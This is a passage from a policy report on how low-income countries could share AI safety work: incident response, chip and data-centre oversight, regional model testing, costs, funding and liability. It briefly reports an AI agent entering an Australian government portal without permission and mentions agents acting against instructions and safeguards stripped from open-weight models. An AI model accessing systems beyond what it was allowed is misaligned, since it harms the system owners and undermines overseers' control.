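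But some of these teams can do very little. World Bank experts say that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. That would be five of the world's roughly 25 low-income countries. Gill was right that the gap is wide, but many poor countries now have a team and need to make it work. An African country without one may be able to turn to AfricaCERT, the continent's forum of response teams, as a last resort.

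#### What to report

A reporting law has to define an AI incident, and governments haven't agreed on a definition. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Elham Tabassi, formerly the chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, called for standard definitions. Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, complained that current reporting systems don't record why an incident happened (Goreja, in *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales*). Such reports would be especially unhelpful to a small country, which would see too few incidents at home to work out the causes itself.

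### Policing chips and data centres

Enforcing chip controls starts with customs officers at the border. An AI server usually shares a customs heading with an ordinary computer, so to spot an illegal shipment an officer has to recognise the model number, know that the chips inside need a licence and have some reason to doubt the stated buyer. There seems to be no published count of customs services that can do this.

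The countries that most need skill in controlling chip exports have begun to act. Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips since July 2025. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Rwanda and Barbados handle too few of these chips to need a specialist unit, although smugglers may look for countries without one.

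Inspecting a data centre takes less AI expertise than testing a model. A large data centre also needs land, water and a grid connection, so officials usually know about it before it opens. Chile had no special AI law when, in February 2024, an environmental court revoked part of Google's permit for a $200 million data centre because of the water it would use in a region with a long drought. By September Google had withdrawn the original application and committed to an air-cooled design, according to the World Bank.

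Most governments could keep a register of large computing sites, because electricity companies already have much of the information. Each Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a town. But 16 of them, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, need only about 11 kilowatts. An inspector looking for unusual electricity use could easily miss a cluster just above that limit.

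It is also hard to know what the chips are doing. An inspector can count every machine in a Malaysian data centre without learning who is renting them. The American rule of November 2026 depends on who the renter is, so a host government that wanted to check compliance itself would need the operator's customer records and the legal power to demand them.

### Who could test for countries that can't

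Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years. Including them in discussions without giving them that capacity is therefore "ceremonial", he argued. He offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing, with experts who would help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems, the Rwandan news site KT Press reported.

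He is probably right about most states, at least when it comes to testing for dangerous capabilities. Checking whether a chatbot understands a nurse is much easier and suits different institutions, and many countries could start now.

| Who does the testing | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A national institute | Whether a model works in the country's languages and public services | Dangerous capabilities, unless it has rare specialists and special access |
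| A shared regional centre | The same for languages that several countries speak, and perhaps some advanced tests | Whether a model works in a particular hospital or court |
| Another country's institute | What a model can do at its most dangerous | Accuracy, or the strength of safeguards, in languages it didn't test |
| The UN's network of 27 centres | Common methods and trained people | Whether a particular model is safe to use, unless a centre also runs tests |

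#### Borrowed results

A country can rely on a foreign test that measures something unaffected by where the user is, such as a model's ability to break into a certain kind of network. Tests of safeguards or medical accuracy in English are much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in Tigrinya.

A health minister couldn't tell from a good test score, even one in the right language, whether patients will do better. Nurses may ignore correct advice, or the clinic may not stock the drug the model recommends. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Testers in London therefore rarely have this evidence to share, and a local trial may be the only way to get it.

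The timing of tests also limits how far a country can rely on another country's results. Tabassi said in Delhi that nobody can reliably predict most of the worrying incidents before people start using a system. If so, each country needs someone to monitor the system once it is in use, however good the foreign test was.

#### A shared African centre

A regional centre could save a lot of repeated work. Swahili is widely spoken in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and eastern Congo, so one set of 3,000 questions could serve several health ministries. A centre that represented twenty governments would also have a better chance of getting early access from a developer than any of them alone.

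Rwanda has relevant experience because it has run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of AI products. However, KT Press gives no figures for the proposed centre's staff or computers and names no country that has agreed to use it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which accuses Rwanda of backing rebels on its territory, might not want a Rwandan agency to judge the software in its ministries. The African Union institute that Orembo proposes would avoid some of that distrust, but it would probably take longer to set up because many governments would have to agree on its rules.

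Either version would need people in other countries. A centre in Kigali could employ the engineers and negotiate access to models, but Nigerian doctors would have to write the medical questions in Hausa, and Ethiopian doctors would have to write the ones in Amharic. Kenya could connect the centre to the institutes' network, which Rwanda has not joined.

Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, made a similar argument at the same UN event. He said that African countries need enough capacity to choose well among the technologies on offer, but that not all of them need to build frontier models.

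Data protection authorities offer a modest precedent for sharing the work. The Australian and British authorities jointly investigated Clearview AI, an American company that had collected images of people's faces from the internet without their consent. But both authorities already had experienced staff and legal powers. A joint test between a strong institute and several weak ones would be closer to a training programme, at least at first.

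#### The UN's centres

The UN supports a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which has 27 centres in five regions, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026). The UN has 193 members, so each centre would serve about seven countries on average.

The network could spread good test methods quickly, and a trained Malawian engineer would remain useful whichever model her government bought. But in his Bridgetown speech, Guterres presented the network as a way to build capacity. He described no power for a centre to demand a model from OpenAI or stop a ministry from buying one.

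Gill told Goldberg that the planned UN framework should indicate roughly what evaluation capacity a country needs. The framework would be more useful if it set different levels of capacity. Barbados could then aim to check the chatbots its ministries buy, without first having to copy AISI.

### When the duty comes before the capacity

Governments can pass rules much faster than they can train people to enforce them. In 2025 the World Bank assessed data protection in 53 economies and found that countries at every income level fell short of the minimum needed to implement and enforce their rules, even where the laws were sound. The Bank uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying another country's best practices without the means to enforce them.

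The same could easily happen with AI laws. Six economies outside the EU passed general AI laws in 2025 and 2026, and the laws in Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam sort systems into risk tiers, much as the EU's does. There is little evidence yet on how well any of them work. The EU has postponed most of its own obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, partly because technical standards were late.

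A rule that nobody can enforce may be worse than no rule. If a law requires a safety test before a hospital can use a model, but the regulator has no testers, an official may file the developer's own report and approve it. Doctors who see the approval might then check the model's answers less carefully.

The same weakness can make regulators dependent on the companies they supervise. A study of six regulatory sandboxes, including Rwanda's, found them most useful for teaching officials how AI systems work. But the World Bank warns that companies can shape the rules when the regulator is passive. Officials who learn about a model only from its developer may also not know what to ask about its faults.

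Countries can sometimes act without any testing capacity. In January 2026 the Philippines blocked xAI's assistant Grok under a 2012 cybercrime law, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The government lifted the block five days later, after xAI strengthened its safeguards. Officials could see this harm for themselves, but they would have had much more trouble detecting a model that gave slightly wrong drug doses in one regional language.

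For hidden faults like these, a ministry can start from the developer's results and check a sample. Suppose a supplier claims a 1% error rate in Swahili. The ministry asks the model 100 new questions and rejects the claim if it finds four or more errors. If the claim is true, the ministry will wrongly reject it about 2% of the time. If the true error rate is 5%, the ministry will reject the claim about 74% of the time, and a sample of 200 questions with a suitable threshold would catch the higher rate more often. Two or three nurses could mark the answers in a day, and the ministry could repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model.

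## What would the measures cost, and who would pay?

Paying three nurses to mark a chatbot's answers for a day costs a health ministry very little. A whole safety agreement can cost a country much more, in three ways. The country has to pay people to run the measures. If it signed in return for access to AI, it has to buy enough AI to make the access worth having. If a measure delays or restricts the use of AI, the country loses some of the growth that AI would have brought.

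### Running the measures

Britain publishes unusually clear figures. Its science and technology department, DSIT, planned to spend £66 million (about $90 million) on AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

For that money, Britain has an institute with over 100 technical staff that has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report. The 2025/26 budget is about £660,000 per technical employee, so salaries are probably a minor part of the cost. AISI also publishes its testing software, Inspect, which other countries can use for free.

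Smaller institutes cost much less. Canada's AI safety institute opened in 2024 with C$50 million for five years, or roughly US$7 million a year.

Incident response is also expensive, at least in Britain. The 2026 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in the country's networks, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Britain is adding these to a cyber agency that already works well, whereas a poor country would first need an ordinary response team.

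#### What it costs to test one model

Testing a model for local use is cheap, and nearly all the money goes to paying people. Checking four uses in each of five languages takes 6,000 questions. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, cost $18 for a million tokens of input plus a million of output, according to Dennis and colleagues. If each question and each answer took 1,000 tokens, running all 6,000 questions would cost $108.

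Suppose that native speakers with medical or legal training earn $10 an hour. If each question takes 45 minutes to write and check, the questions cost $45,000. If each answer takes 12 minutes to mark, the marking costs $12,000. The first test costs about $57,000 in total, but testing the next model costs about $12,000 because the ministry can reuse the questions.

#### An illustrative budget

The table gives a yearly budget for an imaginary low-income country with 15 million people, a GDP of $12 billion and government revenue of $1.8 billion. All the figures are invented. In the second design, the country shares a testing centre with nine neighbours.

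| Yearly cost | Going alone | Sharing regionally |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response team of 25, with equipment and training | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Testing imported models in local languages | $0.8 million | $0.5 million |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities, with 15 specialists | $4.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Incident reports and a register of large computing sites | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
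| Travel and liaison | None | $0.1 million |
| **Total** | **$6.6 million** | **$3.0 million** |
| **Share of government revenue** | **0.37%** | **0.17%** |

Almost all the saving comes from the tests for dangerous capabilities. A country that left those tests to AISI could spend $2.6 million without any partners, which is $400,000 less than in the shared design. The extra money in the shared design would pay for some specialists in the region who can check the foreign results, and would improve the chance of early access to models.

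Either budget would take less than 1% of this country's revenue, even if every figure doubled. AISI's 2025/26 budget would take 5%. Even so, $3 million is a lot of money for a poor government. It would pay 1,000 nurses for a year if each earned $3,000.

The table also leaves out repairs to the government's own networks, which may be the most useful defence. Replacing 20,000 old computers at $500 each would cost $10 million, or $2 million a year over five years. That alone would raise the shared budget by two-thirds.

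### Buying enough AI to benefit from access

Dennis and colleagues calculated that $18 of AI use a month was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. That would cover sending the model a million tokens a month, which they equate to eight or nine books, and getting as much text back. This is a generous allowance for conversation. Speakers of languages such as Amharic may get less for their money, because models often split their words into more tokens.

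Simple use has become cheaper since early 2025, but people now also give models long tasks, which cost more because they use far more tokens. The table compares the early-2025 figure with a price ten times lower, and with what AISI paid in 2026 for long simulated cyberattacks. It uses the GDP figures implied by the original calculation.

| Use | Cost | Share of monthly GDP per person, India | Share of monthly GDP per person, Ethiopia |
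|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens in and out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $18 | 9% | 17% |
| The same at a tenth of the price | $1.80 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| One long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| One long attack, Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | 43% | 80% |
| One run on the Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 84% | 159% |

A cheaper model such as Amazon's Ergo could realistically cost a tenth as much. The attacks are unusual tasks, but a defender's search of a ministry's network could take a similar amount of work, and a response team might find $168 good value for that. An Ethiopian farmer who wanted a model to work as long on a business plan would have to pay more than a month's average income.

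The cost to a government therefore depends mostly on how many people it wants to reach. In the imaginary country, giving 10,000 nurses and officials $18 of use each a month would cost about $2.2 million a year, or $216,000 at a tenth of the price. Giving it to all 15 million people would cost $3.2 billion a year, more than the government's revenue. Even at the lower price, it would take 18% of revenue.

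Developers could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer doing this in January 2025. They thought it would be difficult because some developers were losing money and customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. That August, OpenAI introduced a subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. It includes less than the $20 plan, but a company that wants Indian users evidently has a reason to offer some discount.

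#### The price of a phone

Many people would also need a better phone, and the cheapest smartphones are becoming scarce. Demand from AI data centres has caused a memory shortage that is raising the prices of phones and computers. The market research company IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, as Android Authority reported in December 2026. A $200 phone costs almost two months of GDP per person in Ethiopia, so the price of the phone may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the model. The shortage also makes it more expensive for governments to replace old computers.

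AI services can also work through ordinary voice calls and text messages, which need no smartphone. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that people worried about the AI divide give these channels too little attention, and mentions a partnership between the companies MTN and Viamo in Rwanda. But voice services need accurate speech recognition. Leading systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, according to Gates Foundation figures in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). Funding better language data may therefore help Yoruba speakers more than discounting AI services would.

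Governments can also waste money on AI. Public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries averages 13% of GDP, about $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. AI is a small but probably growing part of this. Even before AI, technology purchases had a history of failed projects, inexperienced suppliers and contracts that were costly to leave. A $57,000 test before a ministry signs a contract for several million dollars could easily save more than it costs.

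### Growth given up

Many governments in the developing world have little money to spare for AI of any kind. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) argues that their public debt is already high, which leaves little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full budget cost of these policies poorly. He proposes that they instead improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

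If he is right, a poor country loses little by promising not to build frontier AI, because it could not afford to build it anyway. It could lose much more if a safety measure made ordinary AI harder for businesses to use, because using ordinary AI is the opportunity it can afford.

The AI boom may also make borrowing more expensive for these countries. *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026), an opinion piece in The Business Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $194 billion through bonds in the first half of 2026, compared with about $108 billion in all of 2025. It warns that the companies may push up interest rates for governments that borrow from the same investors. It does not measure the effect, but if the imaginary country refinanced $720 million of debt at a rate only 0.25 percentage points higher, it would pay an extra $1.8 million a year, which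 is more than its incident response team costs.

#### A ban on frontier training

Frontier training is rare outside a few countries. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people but produce 87% of notable AI models, host 86% of AI start-ups and attract 91% of the venture capital, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). The other 13% of models includes China's, because the World Bank classes China as an upper-middle-income country.

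A ban on frontier training would cost Malawi or Rwanda almost nothing directly. It would cost more in France or the United Arab Emirates, which have developers that want to train larger models, and in South Korea and the Netherlands, which sell equipment that such training depends on. Poor countries could still lose indirectly if a ban delayed a useful model they would have imported.

#### A delay in using AI

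Limits on use affect every country that uses AI. Suppose AI would add half a percentage point a year to the imaginary country's growth. If a rule delayed all use of AI by a year, the economy would be about 0.5% smaller than it would have been, a loss of $60 million a year until it caught up. That is twenty times the shared safety budget. A one-month delay would cost $5 million a year, still more than the budget.

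Understaffing the regulator therefore costs a country more than it saves. Five extra testers at $30,000 each would cost $150,000 a year, but if they shortened a general delay by a week, the country would gain more than $1.1 million a year.

The cost falls if the rule covers only risky uses. If those account for a tenth of AI's benefits, delaying them by a month costs $500,000 a year, and the country avoids some harm from systems that would have failed the test. A ministry could reasonably test a program that recommends drug doses but let shopkeepers use chatbots to write advertisements without approval.

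Half a percentage point is only an assumption. According to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, the International Monetary Fund has warned that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income ones. The World Bank is more optimistic and says AI could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. But it reports that many of the visible gains in public services come from predictive programs, such as those that improve weather forecasts. Restrictions on frontier models could leave these programs unaffected.

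The loss could be far larger if AI becomes able to do most valuable work. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, assumes this happens, without predicting it, and asks what poor countries should do. He expects growth to come from AI-driven robots and other machines, while exports based on cheap labour become harder to sell. Poor countries would therefore need to own more of these machines, or hundreds of millions of people could fall behind. On that assumption, a rule that kept such machines out of Ethiopian factories for ten years would be ruinous. But AI that powerful would also make accidents and misuse more dangerous, which would strengthen the reasons for caution.

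#### A limit on data centres

Poorer countries have more to lose from limits on data centres than from a ban on training, because many of them hope to attract more data centres. In June 2025, according to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location capacity (data-centre space that companies rent) and upper-middle-income countries had 18%, which left about 5% for poorer countries. A limit on total size that let countries keep what they had would preserve that distribution, while a limit only on very large training sites would leave room for the smaller centres that hospitals and banks use.

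However, a host country would lose less than the price of a data centre, because much of the money goes on imported chips and governments often give up tax to attract the project. India, for example, offers foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047. The World Bank warns of a race to the bottom in which countries compete to offer larger incentives while their debts grow. If neighbouring countries agreed to limit these tax breaks, they would keep more revenue whichever of them won the project.

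### Who would pay?

The imaginary country could just about pay for its own response team and local tests, but it would struggle to buy AI for many of its people. The main proposal for helping such countries is a global fund.

#### The proposed fund

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*.

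Nine months later, the money had not arrived. The target at Bridgetown was still about $3 billion in initial pledges, and the hosts' declaration named no donors, Berliner Zeitung reported. In it, the hosts urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could use, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

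The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out the fullest plan. It proposes a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly for "AI nascent" countries, which have weak infrastructure, little data and few experts. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of these countries reach the next level of AI capacity, with basic computers in universities or ministries and early trials of AI in health or farming.

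The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them over four years, each would get about $8 million a year. With $1 billion, each would get about $2.7 million a year, slightly less than the imaginary country's shared safety budget. Countries in a smaller first group would each get more, but the money would also have to pay for training, data and computers, so only part of it could go to safety.

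Much of the other promised money may not exist. In 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, but according to the United Nations report, several such announcements came without clear sources of money. Even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

#### Ways to raise the money

Most of the UN's ideas for raising money are voluntary. In one, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would need $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly output, at the lower one.

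The UN's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. At that rate, roughly $130 million a year, raising $3 billion would take about 23 years. Governments such as France made the charge compulsory, so a purely voluntary version might raise less.

Bonds could make the money available sooner. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that Gavi can spend the money at once. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. A binding pledge is also harder for a new government to abandon. The UN suggests using such bonds for data centres, but donors would still be paying for the chips long after they were obsolete. Bonds are better suited to training people, whose skills last longer.

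In a debt swap, a creditor would cancel some of a country's debt if the country spent the same amount on AI capacity. This would help a government that would otherwise have repaid the money. A government that was about to default might spend more than it would have without the swap, and the money would go to AI capacity even if the country needed clinics more.

The fund could also pay by results. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, ties payments to agreed targets, much as the ozone fund did with its yearly instalments. A target for AI could be a working response team or a completed set of test questions in Hausa.

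#### Development banks

Development banks already have far more money than the proposed fund would. The IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, committed $71.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to IFC's *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026). The UN's $3 billion target is about 4% of that.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) invests in businesses that can earn a return, such as a data centre or a mobile network. A testing institute earns no return, so its government would need grants or cheap loans to fund it. The UN also expects that countries with the least AI capacity will find private loans extremely hard to get. Ordinary development lending could therefore finance much of the AI that these countries use, but very little of the testing.

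#### Developers

Developers could pay a compulsory levy, but the United States and China are best placed to collect one because most developers are based there. A small importing country could instead charge a fee for testing each model, as the US Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies. If it charged the full $57,000, a developer that expected to earn $50,000 there would probably stay away. If ten countries accepted the same test, each could charge $5,700, and a larger market would make the fee easier to accept.

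Some developers already pay in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Credits probably cost a developer less than their list price, and they encourage the recipient to keep using its models. They are useful for testing, but an institute in a poor country that depended on them would have a reason not to offend the company whose models it was testing. Britain has less of this problem because it pays AISI's staff itself.

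#### Aid and philanthropy

Aid for AI could fall short, as general aid and climate finance have. Even established health programmes are losing funding. International HIV funding fell by 18% in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades, according to the UN's AIDS agency. Poorer countries had $17.6 billion for HIV that year, about a fifth less than they will need annually by 2030.

Donors can still act quickly in an emergency. By September 2026, the United States had committed $887 million to fighting Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (The Standard, *HIV funding squeeze deepens as US commits $887m to DRC Ebola response*, 2026). Donors might respond just as fast to a large AI-assisted attack on African hospitals, but their money would come too late to train the people who could have limited the damage.

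Foundations could help most with work that neither donors nor investors want to finance. According to Gulf News, a white paper that the Emirates Foundation helped launch in September 2026 lists local-language data and independent evaluation among the gaps, and estimates that less than 1% of AI investment goes to social impact. This data and evaluation work is also among the cheapest items in the illustrative budget. A single $5 million grant could pay for almost 90 first tests of the kind described above.

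But grants run out, and a testing centre has to test new models every year. Ten governments paying $600,000 a year each would give the centre in the illustrative budget $6 million a year, and it would lose only a tenth of that income if one government left. Donors could pay for the building, the first computers and the first sets of test questions, and the member governments could pay the salaries.

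## How should responsibilities be divided, and can importing countries hold developers to their share?

A shared testing centre would raise a question of fairness even if its members could easily afford it, because they would be paying to check products that foreign companies sell at a profit. Arguments about who should do such work usually rely on one of four principles.

One principle is that whoever creates a risk should deal with it, as a polluter pays to clean up a river. Canada's UN ambassador, David Lametti, took this view in September 2026, saying that developers should carry responsibility if things go wrong, KT Press reported. A second principle is that whoever is able to deal with the risk should do so, as when a doctor on a flight treats a stranger. A third is that whoever benefits should pay.

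The last principle gives every country the same duties. Leonardo Cervera Navas, of the EU's data protection supervisor, defended it at the UN's Geneva meeting in July. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the safety session, he pointed to civil aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York.

| Principle | Testing before release | Monitoring data centres | Incident response |
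|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever creates the risk | The developer | The company that trains models there | The developer or user whose system caused the incident |
| Whoever is able to act | Developers and a few institutes such as AISI | The host government, with help from chip suppliers | The local response team, using the developer's records |
| Whoever benefits | Developers and their customers | The developer and the host country | Developers and their customers |
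| Equal duties | Every country tests what it imports | Every country watches the sites on its soil | Every country keeps a response team |

All the principles except the risk principle would make Malaysia responsible for the data centres it hosts. Malaysia earns money from them, its officials can enter them, and an equal rule would hold it responsible for them. The risk principle would instead assign responsibility to the company that rents the chips.

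The principles differ most on testing. Britain builds none of the leading models, but AISI is one of the few bodies able to test them, so the ability principle would make British taxpayers pay to test American products. Equal duties would be much harder on poor countries. AISI's budget is about 0.005% of British government revenue, but the same spending would take 5% of revenue in the imaginary low-income country described earlier.

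Part of the disagreement disappears if one country or company can do the work and another can pay for it. If an AI agent breaks into a bank in Barbados at night, the local response team has to disconnect the bank's servers, whoever built the agent. The developer can hand over its records and reimburse the team later. The choice of who acts should therefore depend more on who is able to, and the choice of who pays should depend more on who created the risk.

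That still leaves cases in which nobody suitable can pay. If criminals remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, the developer may have had no way to stop them, and the criminals won't compensate anyone. Under the benefit principle, a small levy on all AI sales could fund compensation in these cases.

### Lighter duties and the risk of havens

One model for unequal duties is the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) links to wider debates about responsibility in technology. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) credits India and its allies with getting the principle into the Paris Agreement. Under Article 4, rich countries should take the lead by cutting emissions across their whole economies, while the agreement only encourages developing countries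 to move towards such cuts.

In one way, the case for lighter duties is stronger for AI than for climate, because poor countries have contributed almost nothing to the frontier. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the Geneva session that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Poor countries also have less to spend. Relative to income, the main AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Bogantes proposed common minimum requirements that each country would phase in as its institutions allowed.

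The main objection is that a developer trying to escape a rule needs only one country without it. Gill warned the same session that developers may move to places with weaker oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking in Bridgetown, warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards.

The poorest countries are unlikely havens for the largest projects. Leading developers now plan data centres that draw a gigawatt of electricity, more than twice what all of Rwanda's power stations can produce. The Gulf states and Malaysia are more realistic hosts, and they could afford to meet the same deadline as everyone else. But some dangerous work needs far less computing power. A group that wanted to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, or adapt one to help design toxins, might need only a few dozen chips and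 could set up almost anywhere.

As the comparison with the ozone treaty showed, extra time is safest for duties whose neglect mostly hurts the country itself. Poorer countries could therefore have later deadlines, along with outside help, for testing imports and running a response team. Hosting dangerous training puts other countries at risk, so limits on it should be the same for all countries from the first day, which would place almost no burden on the poorest.

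Aviation is a better precedent for this split than for identical duties. All countries share the same basic standards for aircraft, but the country where a manufacturer designs a plane certifies the design, so Barbados doesn't have to test a Boeing.

The same limit can burden some countries more than others. The United Arab Emirates would lose projects it could have hosted, while American companies would keep the models they already have. The limit would be fairer if it also applied to new American and Chinese training, and if other countries compensated hosts for some of the lost investment. If the United States and China exempted themselves, they would recreate the division between "haves" and "have-nots" that other states resented in the nuclear treaty. Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, made a similar complaint about proposals to slow AI development, saying that a pace set by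 a handful of companies and countries is not one "the world has agreed to".

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Delegates from poorer countries objected in Geneva that the same few governments and companies usually write the common rules. Pakistan's delegate said that a small number of states and firms set the benchmarks for trustworthy AI through national institutes in which most of the world has no voice, so standards would be "exported rather than shared". He said that a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess, and he wanted the UN to develop safety norms with all countries as equals.

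South Africa's delegate was milder. He credited the EU's AI Act and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with helping to establish a shared baseline, but warned that governance could reinforce existing inequalities. Brazil's delegate wanted developing countries to help make the rules instead of only following them.

Ministers repeated the demand in New York in September. At a Security Council session on AI, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries to use their existing platforms so that others would not push their concerns aside, Outlook India reported.

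These speakers mostly complained about having no say. A related but separate complaint is that safety rules keep the leading developers ahead. This is plausible because tests and audits cost about the same whatever the size of the company. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion, but half for a start-up with $10 million.

Some American officials share the suspicion. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He said that doing both could look like "moat digging". Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports both men's statements.

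The best reply is that a rule can be necessary even if it helps the leaders. Importing countries would still be exposed to dangerous models, whatever the motives of those who wanted to test them. Having no rules would also favour the leaders, who could release what they liked and leave others to deal with the damage. The US government, which has the most to gain from protecting American companies, has shown little interest in binding safety rules, and President Trump dismissed concern about AI risks as a "hoax" at the same UN meetings.

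Many developing countries seem to accept this. In Geneva, Bangladesh's delegate asked for binding legal obligations as well as an equal voice. South Africa later joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for mandatory testing, according to cash.ch. Their complaint is a reason to give them seats where governments write the rules, not an argument against having rules.

A particular rule can still be disguised protectionism. It is easier to defend as a safety measure if it depends on what a system can do rather than who owns it, and if it also applies to the leaders' own systems. World Trade Organization members already accept a similar test for product regulations, which must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety.

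| Rule | What triggers it | Does it bind the leaders? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, as in the September appeal | The release of an advanced model | Yes, before almost anyone else | Mostly safety |
| The US chip rule of November 2026, as it applies in Brazil and Malaysia | Partly the buyer's nationality | American-owned data centres avoid the licence if the exporter files monthly reports | National security, and an advantage for American companies |
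| The veto on chipmaking equipment in MIRI's draft treaty | Any purchase, even by a member | Partly, since the United States and China each need only the other's consent | Some safety, but also a barrier to new rivals |

Even a rule that passes this test can shut out newcomers if it is expensive to follow. Regulators could reduce that problem by publishing the required safety tests in advance, charging small developers less, and exempting systems that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. For example, a Kenyan company that adapts a small open model to answer farmers' questions should not have to pay to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

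### Making developers pay for damage

At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, Berliner Zeitung reported. Something similar had already happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics without permission.

A Barbadian bank that wanted compensation for a break-in by an AI agent would face several obstacles. It would have to show whose agent it was, and the best evidence might be in the developer's records. It would also need a law that makes the developer liable for something nobody told the agent to do. If the bank won at home, it might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, because the developer might own nothing in Barbados.

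Suing in the United States could be difficult too. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts say American law may not cover agents that act against instructions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Congress is drafting bills on the subject. American courts can also decide that foreign victims should sue in their own country. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, a New York court ruled that the case belonged in India. The company later settled there for $470 million, though India had originally sought about $3 billion.

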